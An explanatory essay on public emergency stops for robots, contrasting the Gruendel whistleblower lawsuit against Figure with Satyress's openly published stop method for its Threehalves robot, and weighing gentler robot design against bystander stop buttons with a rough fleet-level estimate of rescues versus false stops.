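Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids for workplaces and homes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

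Gruendel alleges that when he arrived in 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, risk assessments or incident-reporting system. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and cutting a gash 6 millimetres deep in its steel door. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes his efforts to get an emergency stop button to protect employees near the robots. In his account, Figure seemed to cooperate at first but then largely abandoned the project.

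Kalil (2025) lists further allegations in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, including that Figure dropped a certification for its emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". Gruendel also claims that after investors had committed their money, the company scaled back a safety plan it had shown them.

Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he received a raise less than two months before he was fired. In a public post about Figure's battery in June 2025, he wrote that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first. Figure's lawyers could use the post against him, though he might have written that about the battery while having serious concerns about the rest of the robot.

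No ruling on the allegations appears to have been reported. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that one of the California laws in the case presumes retaliation if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. The employer can rebut this presumption. Gruendel might win on that point without the court having to decide whether the robots were dangerous or the stop was inadequate.

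The lawsuit is therefore suggestive but unproven evidence about incentives, though the pressures it describes are plausible. A visible stop button costs money, may spoil the robot's appearance and reminds investors that the product can go wrong. The people it protects are often not the ones who pay for the robot. If Gruendel's account is accurate, these pressures were strong enough to delay a stop meant for Figure's own employees, and passers-by have even less influence over a robot maker.

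### A robot with instructions for stopping it

Satyress, a Californian start-up, by contrast advertises how to stop its robot, Threehalves. The four-legged machine has a humanlike upper body and is built for forestry and disaster work under a human operator's control. The robot attracted wide attention in July 2026, although its stop instructions had been on the company's website for more than a year. The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top* gives its height as just under 7 feet and its weight as 240 pounds (about 109 kilograms).

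A person can press an emergency button on the stomach of Satyress's robot. If they can't get that close, they can puncture one of the air reservoirs in its chest and on its back. The company's drawings show a knife and a gun as ways to do this. The loss of pressure triggers pins that lock all the joints. Satyress told The Debrief that no software can be guaranteed free of control problems, and that this method locks the brakes from a distance without necessarily ruining the robot.

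This kind of stop is useful because it works by removing something the robot needs in order to move. A broken hose should also lock the joints, and the stop doesn't rely on the operator's software or an AI model. A public robot could have a pull handle that releases the air, so nobody would have to fire a gun near people. Locked joints suit Threehalves better than a two-legged robot because Threehalves has a wide base, but they wouldn't by themselves stop the chain of a petrol chainsaw it was holding.

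Satyress also wants people to see that its robot is dangerous. The company's founder, Beau Gaston, chose an intimidating design to signal what the machine can do, according to Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs*. The robot's horns keep it from fitting easily through an ordinary door. The design may keep strangers away, but a robot that helps patients out of bed can't use the same approach.

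Satyress's openness about its robot's weak points doesn't show that the market rewards safety. FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* describes a side project by two people with a half-built prototype, and Satyress expects a commercial version to be more than two years away. The company has no commercial customers who might be put off, and the unusual instructions brought it free publicity. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a reposted Newsweek article, contrasts the company with competitors that advertise what their robots can do. It is unknown whether Satyress would still show the weak points on a robot it was selling to hospitals.

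### Would gentler robots make the button unnecessary?

Some of the effort that goes into bystander stops might be better spent on designing robots that don't hurt people. A button can't prevent a fast blow, and bystanders often fail to notice or use one. Sárosi found that recent work on physical safety emphasises bodies that give way on contact and sensors that help robots avoid collisions. These features may be enough for a small, slow robot.

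Makers of gentler robots are more cautious. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* describes a robot that is smaller and lighter than earlier machines of its kind, with joints that can stop when they detect contact. The guide still warns that improper use can cause injury or death, and that the robot lacks the certifications for use in consumers' homes. *Safety*, in the Pupper v3 documentation, describes a small four-legged robot with limited motor force and flexible joints. It too has an emergency stop on its back.

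Humanoids are also harder to make gentle because people want them to do heavy work. A robot strong enough to lift a patient can crush a hand, and soft padding doesn't protect people from a kitchen knife the robot is holding. Erikk Cass of iMerit argues in Koetsier's article that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. Its sensors may then be operating in a situation that nobody tested.

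Better sensing weakens the case for a public stop button. Suppose 10,000 humanoids each have 100 close encounters with people a day, and one encounter in 100,000 becomes dangerous, which makes ten dangerous encounters a day across the fleet. If sensors and soft bodies prevent harm in 99% of them, about 36 a year remain. A button that led to a rescue in 40% of those would help about 15 people a year.

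If each robot also had one false stop a year, there would be nearly 700 false stops for every rescue, compared with 100 in the earlier delivery-robot example. The public button is therefore much easier to justify if it triggers a mild stop that rarely makes the robot fall.
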